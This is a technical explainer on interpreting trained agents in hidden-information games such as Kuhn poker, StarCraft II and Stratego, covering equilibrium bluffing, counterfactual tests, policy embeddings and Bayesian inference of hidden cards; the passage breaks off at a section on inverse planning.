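# Interpreting learned policies in multi-agent games with hidden information

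## Hidden information, policies and observers

An imperfect-information game is one in which at least one player knows something that another does not. In poker, for example, each player sees their own cards but not the opponent's. Researchers have trained computer agents to beat leading humans at several such games. OpenAI Five defeated the world champions of the video game Dota 2 in April 2019 (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a later program, Ataraxos, which won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1 in a series against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player of the board game Stratego.

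In both systems, a neural network chooses the moves or proposes them to a search procedure. OpenAI Five's network has about 159 million parameters, none of them labelled. Interpreting such a network means using its behaviour or internal activity to work out what produces its actions. Hidden information makes this harder because the person interpreting the agent usually has a different view of the game from the one the agent acts on.

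### The games and what they hide

Kuhn poker is a toy version of poker, small enough to write out in full. Two players each put one chip in the pot and draw one card from a deck containing a Jack, a Queen and a King. The third card stays face down. The first player checks or bets one more chip, and after a check the second player has the same choice. Whoever faces a bet calls or folds. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. The game state is everything that is true at a given moment, here both players' cards and the betting so far. A player's observation is the part of the state that the player can see, and the player's own card is private information.

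In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. They typically see only the parts of the map where they have units, and fog of war hides the rest. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) point out in *StarCraft II* that players must send units to scout if they want to understand the opponent's strategy.

Other games hide different information. In Texas hold'em, the standard form of poker, each player holds two cards that the others can't see, which form one of 1,326 possible hands. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players can see everyone's cards except their own. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than $10^{33}$ possible ways. The opponent sees where the pieces are but learns what a piece is only when it fights. In Dota 2, which is played by two teams of five, teammates all see the parts of the map visible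 to their team's units and buildings, and fog hides the rest.

### The formal model

Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making*, give a model that covers all of these games. Slightly simplified, it has the following parts:

- players $i = 1, \dots, N$;
- world states $w$, one of which is the starting state;
- actions: the players' joint action $a$ moves the game from $w$ to a new state $w'$ with probability $T(w' \mid w, a)$;
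- a reward $R_i(w, a)$ for each player;
- an observation function $O_i(w, a, w')$ for each player, with a private part that only player $i$ receives and a public part that everyone receives.

Chance events such as the deal can count as the moves of an extra player whose policy is fixed and known. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) divides a poker player's observations into a private part, which is the player's own cards, and a public part, which is the cards on the table and the bets.

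As the game goes on, player $i$ accumulates a record of observations and of its own actions:

$$s_i = (o_i^0, a_i^0, o_i^1, a_i^1, \dots, o_i^t).$$

A complete history $h$ of the game contains every state and every player's actions. Many histories can leave player $i$ with the same record $s_i$, and together they form an information set, $I_i(s_i) = \{h : s_i(h) = s_i\}$. In Kuhn poker, when the first player is dealt the Queen, their information set has two members, since the opponent has either the Jack or the King. In StarCraft II, the set covers every base and army that the opponent could have built out of sight. *MAPLE* (2026), a paper on search in such games, notes that information sets can grow exponentially when play reveals little.

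A policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid s_i)$ gives the probability of each action for each record. Its input is the record and never the state, so it must give the same probabilities in every history of an information set. In Kuhn poker each player acts in six information sets and has two actions in each, so six numbers describe a whole policy. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes AlphaStar, a StarCraft II agent that chooses among roughly $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step. AlphaStar's policy is a neural network that receives every observation since the start of the game.

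### Mixed strategies, equilibrium and self-play

Good play under hidden information is often random. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) illustrates this with matching pennies, where two players each choose heads or tails and the first wins if the choices match. If the second player can see the first player's coin, they can win every time by picking the other side. If they can't see it, the first player can exploit any predictable habit, so the second player does best by choosing heads or tails at random with equal probability. A policy that randomizes with fixed probabilities is called a mixed strategy.

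Two players who both choose at fifty-fifty are in equilibrium, or more exactly a Nash equilibrium: neither can gain by changing policy alone. With $u_i(\pi)$ for player $i$'s expected total reward under the joint policies $\pi$, and $\pi_{-i}$ for everyone else's policies, the condition is

$$u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) \ge u_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every alternative } \pi_i'.$$

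The amount each player could gain by switching to their best alternative policy measures how far a set of policies is from equilibrium. Suppose the second player shows heads 60% of the time while the first still plays fifty-fifty. The first player could switch to heads every time and earn $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$ per round instead of 0. The second player can't gain by switching, because the first plays fifty-fifty. Fan and Farina call the average of the players' gains exploitability, which here is $(0.2 + 0)/2 = 0.1$.

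How useful an equilibrium is depends on the reward functions. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) explains that equilibria in a two-player zero-sum game, where $R_1 = -R_2$, are interchangeable, so a player can take its part from any of them and keep the same worst-case guarantee. Equilibria lose this property in a team game with one shared reward, $R_1 = \dots = R_N$. *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses the usual name for this case, the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Here a policy's value depends on its teammates' policies, and a team can settle into an equilibrium well below the best one. Dota 2 has both structures, with cooperation inside each team and competition between them, and OpenAI Five's training subtracted the opposing team's reward from each team's own.

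Agents usually learn their policies through self-play, playing against or alongside copies of themselves. OpenAI Five played its latest version in 80% of training games and older versions in the rest. *Near-Optimal Learning of Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information* (Bai, Jin and colleagues, 2023) restates a standard result that gives a theoretical reason to expect self-play to work in two-player zero-sum games. If each learner's regret (its total shortfall against the best fixed policy in hindsight) grows more slowly than the number of games, the learners' policies, averaged over training, approach an equilibrium.

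Large systems have no such certificate. Plain self-play can cycle through policies in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so the AlphaStar team trained a league of agents, some of which existed only to find weaknesses in the main ones. A habit in the finished policy may therefore be a response to opponents that no outside observer has encountered. Match results do not establish equilibrium either. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 public games, but 29 teams beat it. Fan and Farina compute exploitability exactly in mid-sized games, but finding the best counter-policy in a very large game is so hard that researchers mostly rely on matches against fixed opponents. Explaining a StarCraft agent's move as "what equilibrium requires" therefore assumes that the agent plays an equilibrium policy.

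### Three questions about an action

An observer may want to know why the agent chose an action, what it believed, and what it would have done in different circumstances. People often treat these as one question in ordinary conversation, which does little harm in a game like chess, where both players see the whole board. When information is hidden, each question needs different evidence.

Strictly, an agent's action depends on its record, what the network computes from that record and, if the policy is mixed, a random draw. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain the whole policy, a sequence of play, or a single action. Its basic setting is one agent that sees the full state, with partial observation and multiple agents as extensions. Those extensions change the problem considerably. Sokota and colleagues observe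 that choosing a move in chess or Go is conceptually simple, because the right move is the one that leads to the most valuable position. Under imperfect information, the value of a decision also depends on what the players would have done in situations that never arose, because those choices determine what an action reveals. Explaining one bet therefore involves explaining what the policy would do with other cards.

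What the agent took to be true is a matter of belief, a probability distribution over the histories in its information set. If the other players' policies are known, probability theory fixes what the belief ought to be:

$$b(h \mid s_i) \;\propto\; p_{\text{chance}}(h) \prod_{j \ne i} \pi_j(h),$$

where $\pi_j(h)$ multiplies together the probabilities of player $j$'s actions along $h$. Player $i$'s own choices drop out, since they are equally likely in every history of the set. A player who has just picked up the Queen should give the Jack and the King even odds. After the opponent bets, the right odds depend on how often that opponent bets with each card.

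This formula gives what an agent could know. The agent's network may not represent any such distribution, and even if it does, the agent may not report it if asked or use it to choose an action. Ataraxos is unusual in having a separate belief network, which its builders trained on self-play games that recorded the true identity of every hidden piece. To choose a move, the program samples possible arrangements from that network and plays out its candidate moves under each of them. OpenAI Five has no such component, so any beliefs it holds about the fog are somewhere in the 4,096-unit memory it uses for all its decisions.

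Answering "What would it have done otherwise?" requires a counterfactual explanation, which Saulières defines as one that finds which part of the input must change for the output to change. Saulières reports that this type is under-represented in the field. When information is hidden, an observer has to specify which change is meant. Changing the opponent's hidden card from a Queen to a King cannot affect the agent's action probabilities at that decision, because the agent's record is the same, but changing the agent's own card may affect them.

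*Instrumenting Failure* (2026) applies a test of this kind to language models playing small games. It groups decisions by seat and legal moves, collects the different prompts the model saw in each group, and checks whether the action changes when the state does. The share of decisions that ignored the state was 0 for Qwen in Kuhn poker and at most 0.21 in Leduc, a slightly larger poker game. In many of the results across games and models, the model responded to the state at some decisions and ignored it at others. A high share is not always a fault, because the reference policy used for comparison also ignored the state in some conditions.

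### Who is looking

Kovařík and colleagues draw Kuhn poker three times, once as the public sees it, once as the first player sees it, and once with all the cards face up. The drawings differ because each observer has different information, and the explanations available to each observer differ for the same reason.

Suppose the agent plays first and bets with the Jack, while its opponent holds the Queen. The agent sees its own card and knows only that the opponent has either the Queen or the King. An observer with the same view has all the information available to the policy and can ask which parts of it affected the decision to bet. The opponent sees the Queen and the bet, but cannot tell whether the agent is bluffing with the Jack or betting with the King. A spectator who sees only the betting cannot rule out any of the six possible deals.

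The full replay shows both cards. It gives the most information of any view, since a complete history determines what every player had observed, and a careful viewer can always reduce it to the agent's record. It is also the easiest view to misuse. A viewer who sees the Queen may say that the agent bet because a bluff could beat the opponent's card. That cannot be right, because the policy would have bet with the same probability against a King. Unlike the agent's view, the replay can show whether a belief was correct.

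The same mistake is harder to spot in StarCraft II. Suppose an agent builds defences against aircraft, and the replay shows that the opponent has an aircraft factory hidden by the fog of war. Restricting the replay to the agent's observations shows whether a scout ever saw the factory. If none did, the agent may have inferred the factory's existence from other signs, or it may build those defences in every game. To find out which, a researcher needs to examine more games or rerun the network with changed inputs.

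Even the agent's view takes some care to reconstruct, because it can differ from what a spectator sees on screen. AlphaStar's observations omit some attributes of enemy units outside its camera view, including units that the fog does not cover. OpenAI Five receives about 16,000 values at once at every step, while a human has to click around the map to gather the same information. In Hanabi, every teammate can see the acting player's cards, but the acting player cannot.

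Researchers with access to the whole system can also be misled, because training often uses information that the policy never gets. AlphaStar's value function, which estimates the chance of winning, received both players' views during training. In a simplified test against fixed opponents, agents trained this way won 82% of games on average, compared with 22% for agents whose value function lacked the opponent's information. Finding information about the opponent's army in that value function would not show what the policy itself had inferred.

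### The contrast with a visible board

In chess, Go and Othello, the agent and the observer see the same board and every information set contains one history, so the observer can check an interpretation against the actual position. The best-known example is Othello-GPT, a small language model that Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained in *Emergent World Representations* using only lists of Othello moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorizing particular games does not explain this, because a version trained on games that opened on only three of the four possible first squares still predicted illegal moves just 0.02% of the time.

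Li and colleagues then trained probes, small models that predict a chosen variable from a network's internal activations, to classify each square as black, white or empty. At the best layer, the probes were wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. The researchers next altered the activations until the probe's output matched a board with one square changed, and checked whether the network's predicted moves fit the altered board. They concluded that the network's internal representation of the board could, in certain situations, control its output.

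Othello-GPT learned to make legal moves without trying to win, so it had no strategy to explain. It is a useful comparison because a short program can compute the true board from the list of moves and check whether each probe reading is right. In Kuhn poker, no program can compute the opponent's card from what a player has seen. When the agent has just been dealt the Queen, a probe for the opponent's card can do no better than even odds, however good the network is. The probe would score the same on a network that tracked the odds perfectly as on one that represented nothing about the opponent.

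## Why one action does not show its reason

An analyst can explain a chess move by looking only at the positions it could lead to. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* formally states that when everyone sees the full state, the smallest part of the game relevant to a decision is the current state and whatever can follow it. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, note that nearly every program for such games relies on this fact. Researchers also used it to solve checkers, by splitting the game into smaller independent ones.

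Sokota and colleagues observed that when information is hidden, a decision's value also depends on situations that never arose, such as hands the agent could have held but didn't. Kuhn poker is small enough to check each step of the argument with arithmetic.

### The argument

A policy has one set of action probabilities for each information set, and this restricts the opponent as well as the agent. The opponent sees the agent's bet but not the agent's card, so its response probabilities must be the same whether the agent holds a Jack or a King.

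The opponent's best response to a bet depends on which hands the agent would bet and how often it would bet each one. That response determines what the bet earns, so the value of betting a Jack depends on what the agent would do with a King.

Brown and Sandholm demonstrate this dependence with a game called Coin Toss. A coin lands heads or tails, and only the first player sees it. That player can sell the coin, which earns 50 cents on average if it shows heads and loses 50 cents if it shows tails. Otherwise the second player guesses the side, winning a dollar from the first player if right and paying a dollar if wrong. The second player's best policy is to guess heads 25% of the time. If the two selling prices are swapped, the best policy is to guess heads 75% of the time, even though the choices and payoffs in the guessing stage stay the same. An observer who studied only the guessing stage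 could not explain either policy, because both depend on the price that the first player turned down.

If an agent at equilibrium plays a mixed strategy, choosing between two actions at random, both actions must have the same expected value, since otherwise the agent would gain by always taking the better one. A higher expected value therefore can't be the reason for choosing one of them. The probabilities matter because they stop the opponent from gaining by responding differently, and whether they do depends on how the agent plays all the hands it could hold.

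This last step applies only where the policy mixes actions. If one action is strictly better than the others, its higher value is a good reason for choosing it, although that value still depends on the opponent's policy.

### Kuhn poker in full

*A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (Kuhn, 1950) works out every optimal policy for both players. Kuhn first ruled out moves that cannot help, such as calling with a Jack or folding a King, which left five probabilities to find. The second player has exactly one optimal policy, while the first player has one for each value of a number $a$ between 0 and 1/3.

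| Card | First player opens | First player faces a bet after checking | Second player faces a check | Second player faces a bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | bets with probability $a$ | folds | bets with probability 1/3 | folds |
| Queen | checks | calls with probability $a + 1/3$ | checks | calls with probability 1/3 |
| King | bets with probability $3a$ | calls | bets | calls |

Kuhn defines bluffing as betting with the lowest card and underbidding as checking with the highest. Every policy in the first player's family involves both, except the two at the ends.

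Suppose the first player holds the Jack. The opponent is equally likely to have the Queen or the King. If the first player bets, the Queen folds two times in three, which wins the opponent's ante of 1 chip, and calls otherwise, which costs 2 chips. The King always calls. On average,

$$\text{bet:}\quad \tfrac12\left(\tfrac23 \cdot 1 + \tfrac13 \cdot (-2)\right) + \tfrac12 \cdot (-2) = -1.$$

If the first player checks, the Queen also checks and wins with the higher card, while the King bets and the Jack folds. Either way the first player loses the ante:

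$$\text{check:}\quad \tfrac12 \cdot (-1) + \tfrac12 \cdot (-1) = -1.$$

So "it bet because betting was better" is false. The King's two options also tie, at 7/6 of a chip each. The Queen is different. Checking it earns −1/3 and betting it earns −1/2, because a bet makes the Jack fold and the King call. Here the ordinary kind of explanation works. The average over the three cards is the value of the game to the first player:

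$$\tfrac13\left(-1 - \tfrac13 + \tfrac76\right) = -\tfrac{1}{18}.$$

Kuhn finds it plausible that this small loss is the cost of having to act first.

The second player's calling rate follows from a general formula. *Most Important Fundamental Rule of Poker Strategy* (Ganzfried and Chiswick, 2019) shows that a bluffer breaks even when the opponent calls a bet of size $b$ into a pot of size $P$ with probability $P/(P+b)$. In Kuhn poker that is $2/(2+1) = 2/3$. When the first player has the Jack, the second player has the King half the time and always calls with it. Calling with the Queen one time in three brings the overall rate to 2/3.

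The ratio of three King bets to one Jack bet comes from the opponent's decision with the Queen. Let the first player bet the Jack with probability $x$ and the King with probability $y$. Calling with the Queen wins 2 chips against the Jack and loses 2 against the King, while folding always loses 1. Each of the six deals is equally likely, so a second player who always calls with the Queen does better than one who always folds it by

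$$\frac{(2x - 2y) - (-x - y)}{6} = \frac{3x - y}{6}$$

chips per hand. If $y$ is below $3x$, the opponent should always call, and if it is above $3x$, the opponent should always fold. Neither response gains anything when $y = 3x$.

### What the bluff does for the King

If the first player always bets the King but never bluffs with the Jack, a bet reveals the King, so the opponent folds every Queen. Betting the King then earns 1 chip instead of an average of 7/6. The best possible result with the other two cards is unchanged, so the value of the game falls from −1/18 to −1/9. The entire loss occurs in hands where the first player holds the King, so someone who studied only the Jack hands would find that bluffing made no difference to the average result.

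*Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (Ganzfried, Nowak and Pinales, 2018) describes the same mechanism in a three-player version with an added Ace. If a player bets only with the Ace and sometimes the King, the others will call only with the Ace. Betting the King then loses a chip whenever someone has the Ace, and no worse hand ever calls. If the player also bets the Jack sometimes, an opponent with a Queen or King faces a harder decision.

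In the two-player game, however, the bluff is necessary only if the policy also bets the King. At $a = 0$, the first player never bets either card and still loses only 1/18 of a chip per hand on average. Equilibrium fixes the ratio between the two betting frequencies but not the frequencies themselves. An agent with $a = 0.3$ bluffs six times as often as one with $a = 0.05$, and both play equilibrium strategies.

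This freedom depends on the bet size. Kuhn shows that if the bet is smaller than the ante, the first player has one optimal policy, which always bets the King and bluffs at a fixed rate. If the bet is between one and two antes, the first player never bluffs. Other poker games allow a different kind of freedom. *Observable Perfect Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) analyses a game in which the first player has either a winning or a losing hand and can bet 0, 1 or 2 into a pot of 1, after which the second player calls or folds. At equilibrium, the first player never bets 1, and the second player can plan to call such a bet with any probability from 1/2 to 2/3. Ganzfried proves that four standard rules for choosing among equilibria don't narrow this range, and proposes a new rule that selects 5/9. Without such a rule, equilibrium doesn't determine whether an agent should call this bet 60% of the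 time or 55%.

Match results may not reveal which equilibrium an agent plays. Ganzfried and colleagues played two different equilibrium agents against the same ten programs from a class project. After the opponent checked, one agent bluffed a quarter of the time with a Jack or Queen, and the other never did. The two agents' total winnings were almost identical.

### Explaining the action, the information set and the policy

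Suppose an agent opens with a bet while holding the Jack, and the opponent folds the Queen. An explanation can address this single bet, everything the agent does with a Jack in that position, or the policy as a whole.

Betting and checking tied on the information the agent had, and a random draw decided between them, so there is very little to explain about why it bet this time instead of checking. In the replay, betting looks better because it earns 0 on average against the Queen, while checking earns −1. That difference can't be the agent's reason for betting, because it could not see the Queen.

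An explanation of the information set covers every hand in which the agent acts first with the Jack. It can give the probability of a bet and the value of each action, and this kind of explanation correctly shows why the agent checks the Queen. For the Jack, it shows that betting and checking have equal value, but not why the agent bets 20% of the time instead of 90%, since any rate would earn the same against this fixed opponent.

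Adding the agent's belief doesn't solve the problem. In another version of Coin Toss, Brown and Sandholm have the first player play on 3/4 of the time when the coin lands heads and 1/2 of the time when it lands tails. The second player should then believe that the coin shows heads with probability 0.6, and the best response to that belief is to always guess heads. But a second player who always guesses heads loses badly if the first player switches to playing on only with tails. So the belief and payoffs at the moment of decision are not enough to justify a policy, let alone explain it.

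The whole policy can explain why the agent bets the Jack 20% of the time: it bets the King 60% of the time, and this ratio makes calling and folding equally good for an opponent with the Queen. To explain the 60%, a researcher would have to look at the agent's training, including its starting weights and the opponents it met. Even an exact solver's choice of policy can be arbitrary. Ganzfried and Chiswick mention that their algorithm may have happened to select one equilibrium among several.

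Whole policies quickly become too large to read, and researchers have tried different ways to make them readable. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) uses language models to write policies as computer programs. The paper reports that its best program for repeated Leduc poker estimates its chance of having the better hand and how often the opponent folds, then uses both estimates to calculate the value of a raise. Against an opponent who always calls, the estimated folding rate drops close to zero, and a reader can trace in the code how this affects the calculation. This program does have a local reason for a bluff, because it compares the estimated values of its options.

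Ganzfried and Chiswick instead looked for a rule that people could remember. They solved 100,000 random games with a ten-card deck for each of three bet sizes, and measured how often the second player should call. The formula $P/(P+b)$ alone predicted these rates with a mean squared error of 0.0086. They reduced the error to 0.0032 by taking account of range advantage $R$, the probability that the first player has the better hand before either player acts, counting ties as half:

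$$\text{call rate} = \min\left(\tfrac{P}{P+b},\ \tfrac{P}{P+b} - \tfrac{R}{2} + \tfrac14\right).$$

The rule depends on all the hands each player might hold and does not use the second player's actual card. It gives an average calling rate, so a player can't use it to decide which hands to call with.

### Changing a card the agent cannot see

A researcher who tests an explanation by changing one fact should compare the agent's action probabilities before and after the change. The sampled action can differ between two runs even when the probabilities are the same, because the policy makes a new random draw each time. For example, the sampled action may differ after only the opponent's hidden card is changed, although the probabilities at that decision can't change because the agent's record stays the same.

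Replaying the whole hand with a different hidden card can make that card appear to affect the agent's decision directly. Suppose the agent checks with a Queen, the opponent bets with a King, and the agent calls. If the hand is replayed with a Jack in place of the King, the opponent bets only a third of the time, so in most replays the agent has no bet to call. The agent's behaviour changes because its record of the hand has changed. The explanation should mention the missing bet, which the agent could observe, and treat the card as a cause of the opponent's behaviour.

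Saliency maps are limited for the same reason. They score each part of an input by how much a small change to it would alter the output. The opponent's card is not an input to the policy network, so the network's map has no score for it. A researcher could compute a map over the full game state by first converting the state into the agent's observations, but the hidden card would then score exactly zero.

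A misleading score can appear if the researcher trains a second model to predict the agent's actions from the full state and then maps that model. With $a = 1/3$, the first player in Kuhn poker bets in 2/3 of the hands where the opponent has the Queen, 1/2 where the opponent has the Jack and 1/6 where the opponent has the King. If the model's only input were the opponent's card, that card would score as very informative, as if the agent could sense a strong hand. This happens only because the two players can't hold the same card. Giving the model the agent's own card removes the effect in Kuhn poker. In StarCraft II, a simple model could not make full use of the agent's long record, so similar false effects could remain. A map of AlphaStar's value function, which received both players' views in training, carries a related risk.

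Two other changes are more informative. One is to replace the agent's own Jack with a King, which raises its betting probability from $a$ to $3a$ and shows how the policy uses its private information. The other is to change the opponents during training. If they folded every Queen, betting the Jack would earn −1/2 instead of −1, and a successful learner would come to bluff every time. This comparison gets closest to the reason for the bluff, but it requires solving the game or training the agent again, not just editing the finished network's input.

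### A cruder reason for the same bet

All of this assumes that the agent plays an equilibrium policy. A trained network at best approximates one, and it may bet the Jack simply because such bets tended to win during training.

Very simple learners can produce something like bluffing. Guazzini and Vilone (2009), in *The emergence of bluff in poker-like games*, simulated four players who became more likely to repeat an action after winning chips with it and less likely after losing them. This learning rule takes no account of what other hands the player might have held. The evidence for bluffing is loose, since they inferred it partly from irregularities in how often players raised with middling hands as the pot grew.

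Začiragić, Plaat and Batenburg (2025), in *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker*, compared two learners in a 52-card version of Leduc. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the value of each action and chooses the action with the highest estimate. Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) repeatedly works through the game and shifts probability towards actions that would have done better. Under the right conditions, its average policy approaches an equilibrium. They trained the two against each other for 100,000 games and then recorded another 100,000. CFR attempted more bluffs, and a similar share of each learner's bluffs made the opponent fold.

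Začiragić and colleagues suggest that CFR bluffs to remain unpredictable, while DQN bluffs only when it estimates that a bluff is profitable. They did not test this explanation separately, and they acknowledge that training was too short to guarantee equilibrium play. Their formal definition requires a bluff to have a higher expected value than the passive action, so the Jack bet in Kuhn poker, where the two values are equal, would not count as a bluff.

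The objection is partly right, because a network can bet the Jack without computing anything about the King. In self-play, though, the two hands can influence each other through the opponent's responses. Opponents learn to call if the agent bluffs too often for the number of Kings it bets, which makes bluffing lose, and they learn to fold if it bluffs too rarely, which makes bluffing win. The King explains why the bluffing rate would settle at a particular level, even if the network has learned only "bet the Jack sometimes".

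Several kinds of evidence could show whether this is what happened:

- **Probabilities across the whole policy.** If a network bets both the Jack and the King 30% of the time, the ratio is wrong. A second player who always calls with the Queen would earn 0.1 chips per hand more than one who always folds it. A network that satisfied all the relations in the strategy table would be much harder to dismiss as having a crude habit.
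- **Randomness within one information set.** A DQN that always takes its highest-valued action will either always or never bet when given the same record. It can still bluff 20% of the time overall, by always bluffing in some situations and never in others, but this isn't a mixed strategy.
- **The opponents from training.** If they folded the Queen more than two times in three, betting the Jack really was better and the simple explanation is correct. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), a paper on exploiting weak play in poker, points out that equilibrium policies give up the extra winnings available against opponents like these.
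- **Retraining without the King's bet.** If the agent can no longer bet the King, opponents who keep learning should start calling with the Queen. A bluff then loses 2 chips instead of 1 and should disappear. Opponents whose policies stay frozen would not respond, so the Jack's two options would remain tied. A bluff that disappeared only against learning opponents would support the explanation through the King, while one that persisted against them would look like a habit.

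A good win rate would not show why a policy took an action. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026), a paper on written explanations of poker solver output, distinguishes success against an imperfect opponent from closeness to an equilibrium mixture.

### Compact representations of whole policies

A researcher can write out a policy for Kuhn poker and check all its probabilities, but this soon becomes impractical in larger games. In *Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games* (July 2026), Wang, Yang and colleagues tested whether a neural network could compress a policy into a short list of numbers, called an embedding, that still captures how the policy plays.

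They needed many different policies, so they generated networks with random weights. The usual method of setting initial weights produced policies that all behaved alike, so they replaced it with one that gave more variety. They also created some populations by training policies against mixtures of other policies.

Two of the researchers' methods started from the policy network's weights. One was trained to reconstruct the weights, and the other to reconstruct the action probabilities they produced. Two more methods used records of play. A trajectory encoder learned to place records from the same policy close together and records from different policies far apart. The other method, adapted from earlier work by Grover and colleagues, learned to identify the policy and predict its actions. For comparison, the researchers used the complete table of action probabilities.

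They then trained a linear predictor on each representation to estimate the policy's average payoff against an opponent who chose moves uniformly at random. The table shows how much each predictor reduced the squared error compared with always guessing the average across policies. Besides the two poker games, it includes Liar's Dice, in which players make claims about hidden dice, and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, in which players can't see each other's marks.

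| Representation | Kuhn poker (12 information sets) | Leduc poker (936) | Liar's Dice (about 1,024) | Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe (about 500,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete table | 71.9% | 22.0% | 63.7% | too large |
| Trajectory encoder | 71.1% | 27.8% | 56.6% | 9.0% |
| Grover method | 72.4% | 32.3% | 67.2% | 48.5% |
| Either method based on weights | 0.0% | 0.0% | not tested | not tested |

The failure of the weight-based methods suggests that networks with similar weights need not play similarly. Records of play were more useful. In Leduc, embeddings of these records gave better predictions than the complete table, even though the embeddings had only 128 numbers and the table had 2,808.

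The trajectory encoder was better at recognizing individual policies. Given five reference records from each of 500 policies, a linear classifier using the encoder's embeddings identified which policy had produced a new record 47.9% of the time in Kuhn poker, 57.8% in Leduc and 97.5% in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe. Random guessing would be right 0.2% of the time.

Recognizing a policy was much easier than finding its weaknesses. Wang and colleagues used the embeddings to choose a counter-policy from a library of 450. In Liar's Dice, these choices earned 0.351 per game, compared with 0.343 for always using the policy with the best average record and 0.538 for the best possible choice each time. In Leduc, the corresponding figures were 0.935, 0.923 and 1.899, and the gain over the best average policy was not statistically significant.

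A different method better predicted exploitability, which is how much a best-responding opponent would win. It trains one network to play many policies, with an embedding as an extra input that selects the policy, so the researchers could also turn an embedding back into a policy. Its embeddings reduced the prediction error by 19.3% in Kuhn poker and 79.5% in Leduc. Wang and colleagues warn that these results are hard to compare with the others because they come from a different population of policies.

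Most of the policies in these experiments were untrained and had random weights. In Kuhn poker, the trajectory encoder reduced the payoff error by 71.1% for the random population, but by only 20.4% for a population trained to respond to other policies. The embeddings also have no labelled parts. The researchers could use them to sort policies into five levels of aggression, with 79.7% accuracy in Kuhn poker and 56.0% in Leduc, but a level of aggression doesn't show whether an agent bets Jacks and Kings in the right proportion.

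## Inferring hidden information from behaviour

Wang and colleagues used records of play to identify an unknown policy. An observer who already has a model of the policy can use the same records to work out what the agent had probably seen when it acted. The calculation is Bayes' rule. For a hidden state $h$ and an observed action $a$,

$$P(h \mid a) = \frac{P(h)\,\pi(a \mid h)}{\sum_{h'} P(h')\,\pi(a \mid h')}.$$

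Here $P(h)$ is the observer's prior, the probability it gave $h$ before the action, and $\pi(a \mid h)$ is the probability that the policy takes action $a$ given what the agent would observe in $h$. To compare two hidden states, the observer multiplies their prior odds by the ratio $\pi(a \mid h_1)/\pi(a \mid h_2)$. The update depends only on this ratio, so a rare action can change the odds greatly while a common one leaves them unchanged.

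### Reading a bet in Kuhn poker

Take a player who holds the Queen and faces a bet. Before the bet, the opponent was equally likely to have the Jack or the King. In every equilibrium policy that Kuhn found, a player who bets at all does so three times as often with the King as with the Jack. If the bettor bets the Jack with probability $x$, then

$$P(\text{Jack} \mid \text{bet}) = \frac{\tfrac12 x}{\tfrac12 x + \tfrac12 \cdot 3x} = \tfrac14.$$

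If the Jack has probability $p$, a call earns $2p - 2(1-p) = 4p - 2$ chips on average, while a fold always earns −1. The two are equal at $p = 1/4$.

Other observers should draw different conclusions from the same opening bet. The first player never opens with a bet when holding the Queen, so an opponent with the King can be sure that the bet is a bluff, and an opponent with the Jack can be sure that the bettor has the King. A spectator who sees no cards should assign probability 1/4 to the Jack and 3/4 to the King.

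The bluffing rate $x$ cancels out of the calculation. An observer who knows only that the agent plays some equilibrium policy can therefore work out the probability of the Jack after a bet, but not after a check. The table gives the probability that the first player holds the Jack, given that the opponent holds the Queen, for several first-player policies. As before, $a$ is the probability that the first player bets when holding the Jack.

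| First player's policy | Jack, after a bet | Jack, after a check |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium, $a = 0$ | no bet ever occurs | 1/2 |
| Equilibrium, $a = 0.1$ | 1/4 | 0.56 |
| Equilibrium, $a = 0.2$ | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| Equilibrium, $a = 1/3$ | 1/4 | 1 |
| Always bets Jack and King | 1/2 | no check with either card |

At $a = 1/3$ the first player always bets the King, so an opponent who holds the Queen and sees a check knows that the first player has the Jack. At $a = 0$ the first player never bets with either card, so a check leaves the two equally likely, and a bet makes the formula 0/0. An observer who sees a bet then has to assume a mistake or a different policy. The same problem arises whenever a trained agent does something to which the observer's model gives zero probability.

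The last row shows how much the opponent loses by having a wrong model of the agent. Suppose the agent always bets both the Jack and the King, while the opponent believes that it plays an equilibrium policy. After a bet, the opponent, holding the Queen, assigns probability 1/4 to the Jack when the correct probability is 1/2. Calling would break even on average, but the opponent sees no reason to prefer it to folding. If it folds at the equilibrium rate of two times in three, the error costs it an average of 2/3 of a chip each time it faces a bet with the Queen.

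The opponent can correct its model of the agent using the cards shown after a call. Suppose the opponent starts with even odds on the equilibrium policy and the policy that always bets. When the opponent calls with the Queen, the agent is twice as likely to show a Jack under the second policy, so each Jack doubles the odds of that policy, while each King multiplies them by 2/3. After three Jacks and two Kings, the odds are about 3.6 to 1 that the agent always bets. Folded hands show no cards, so an opponent who seldom calls has to rely on how often the agent bets.

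### Inverse planning

In poker everyone knows what the players want. Elsewhere an observer may have to infer an agent's goal as well as its belief, and one common approach is inverse planning. The observer assumes that the agent plans sensibly, works out what it would do with each possible combination of belief and goal, and then applies Bayes' rule to the actions:

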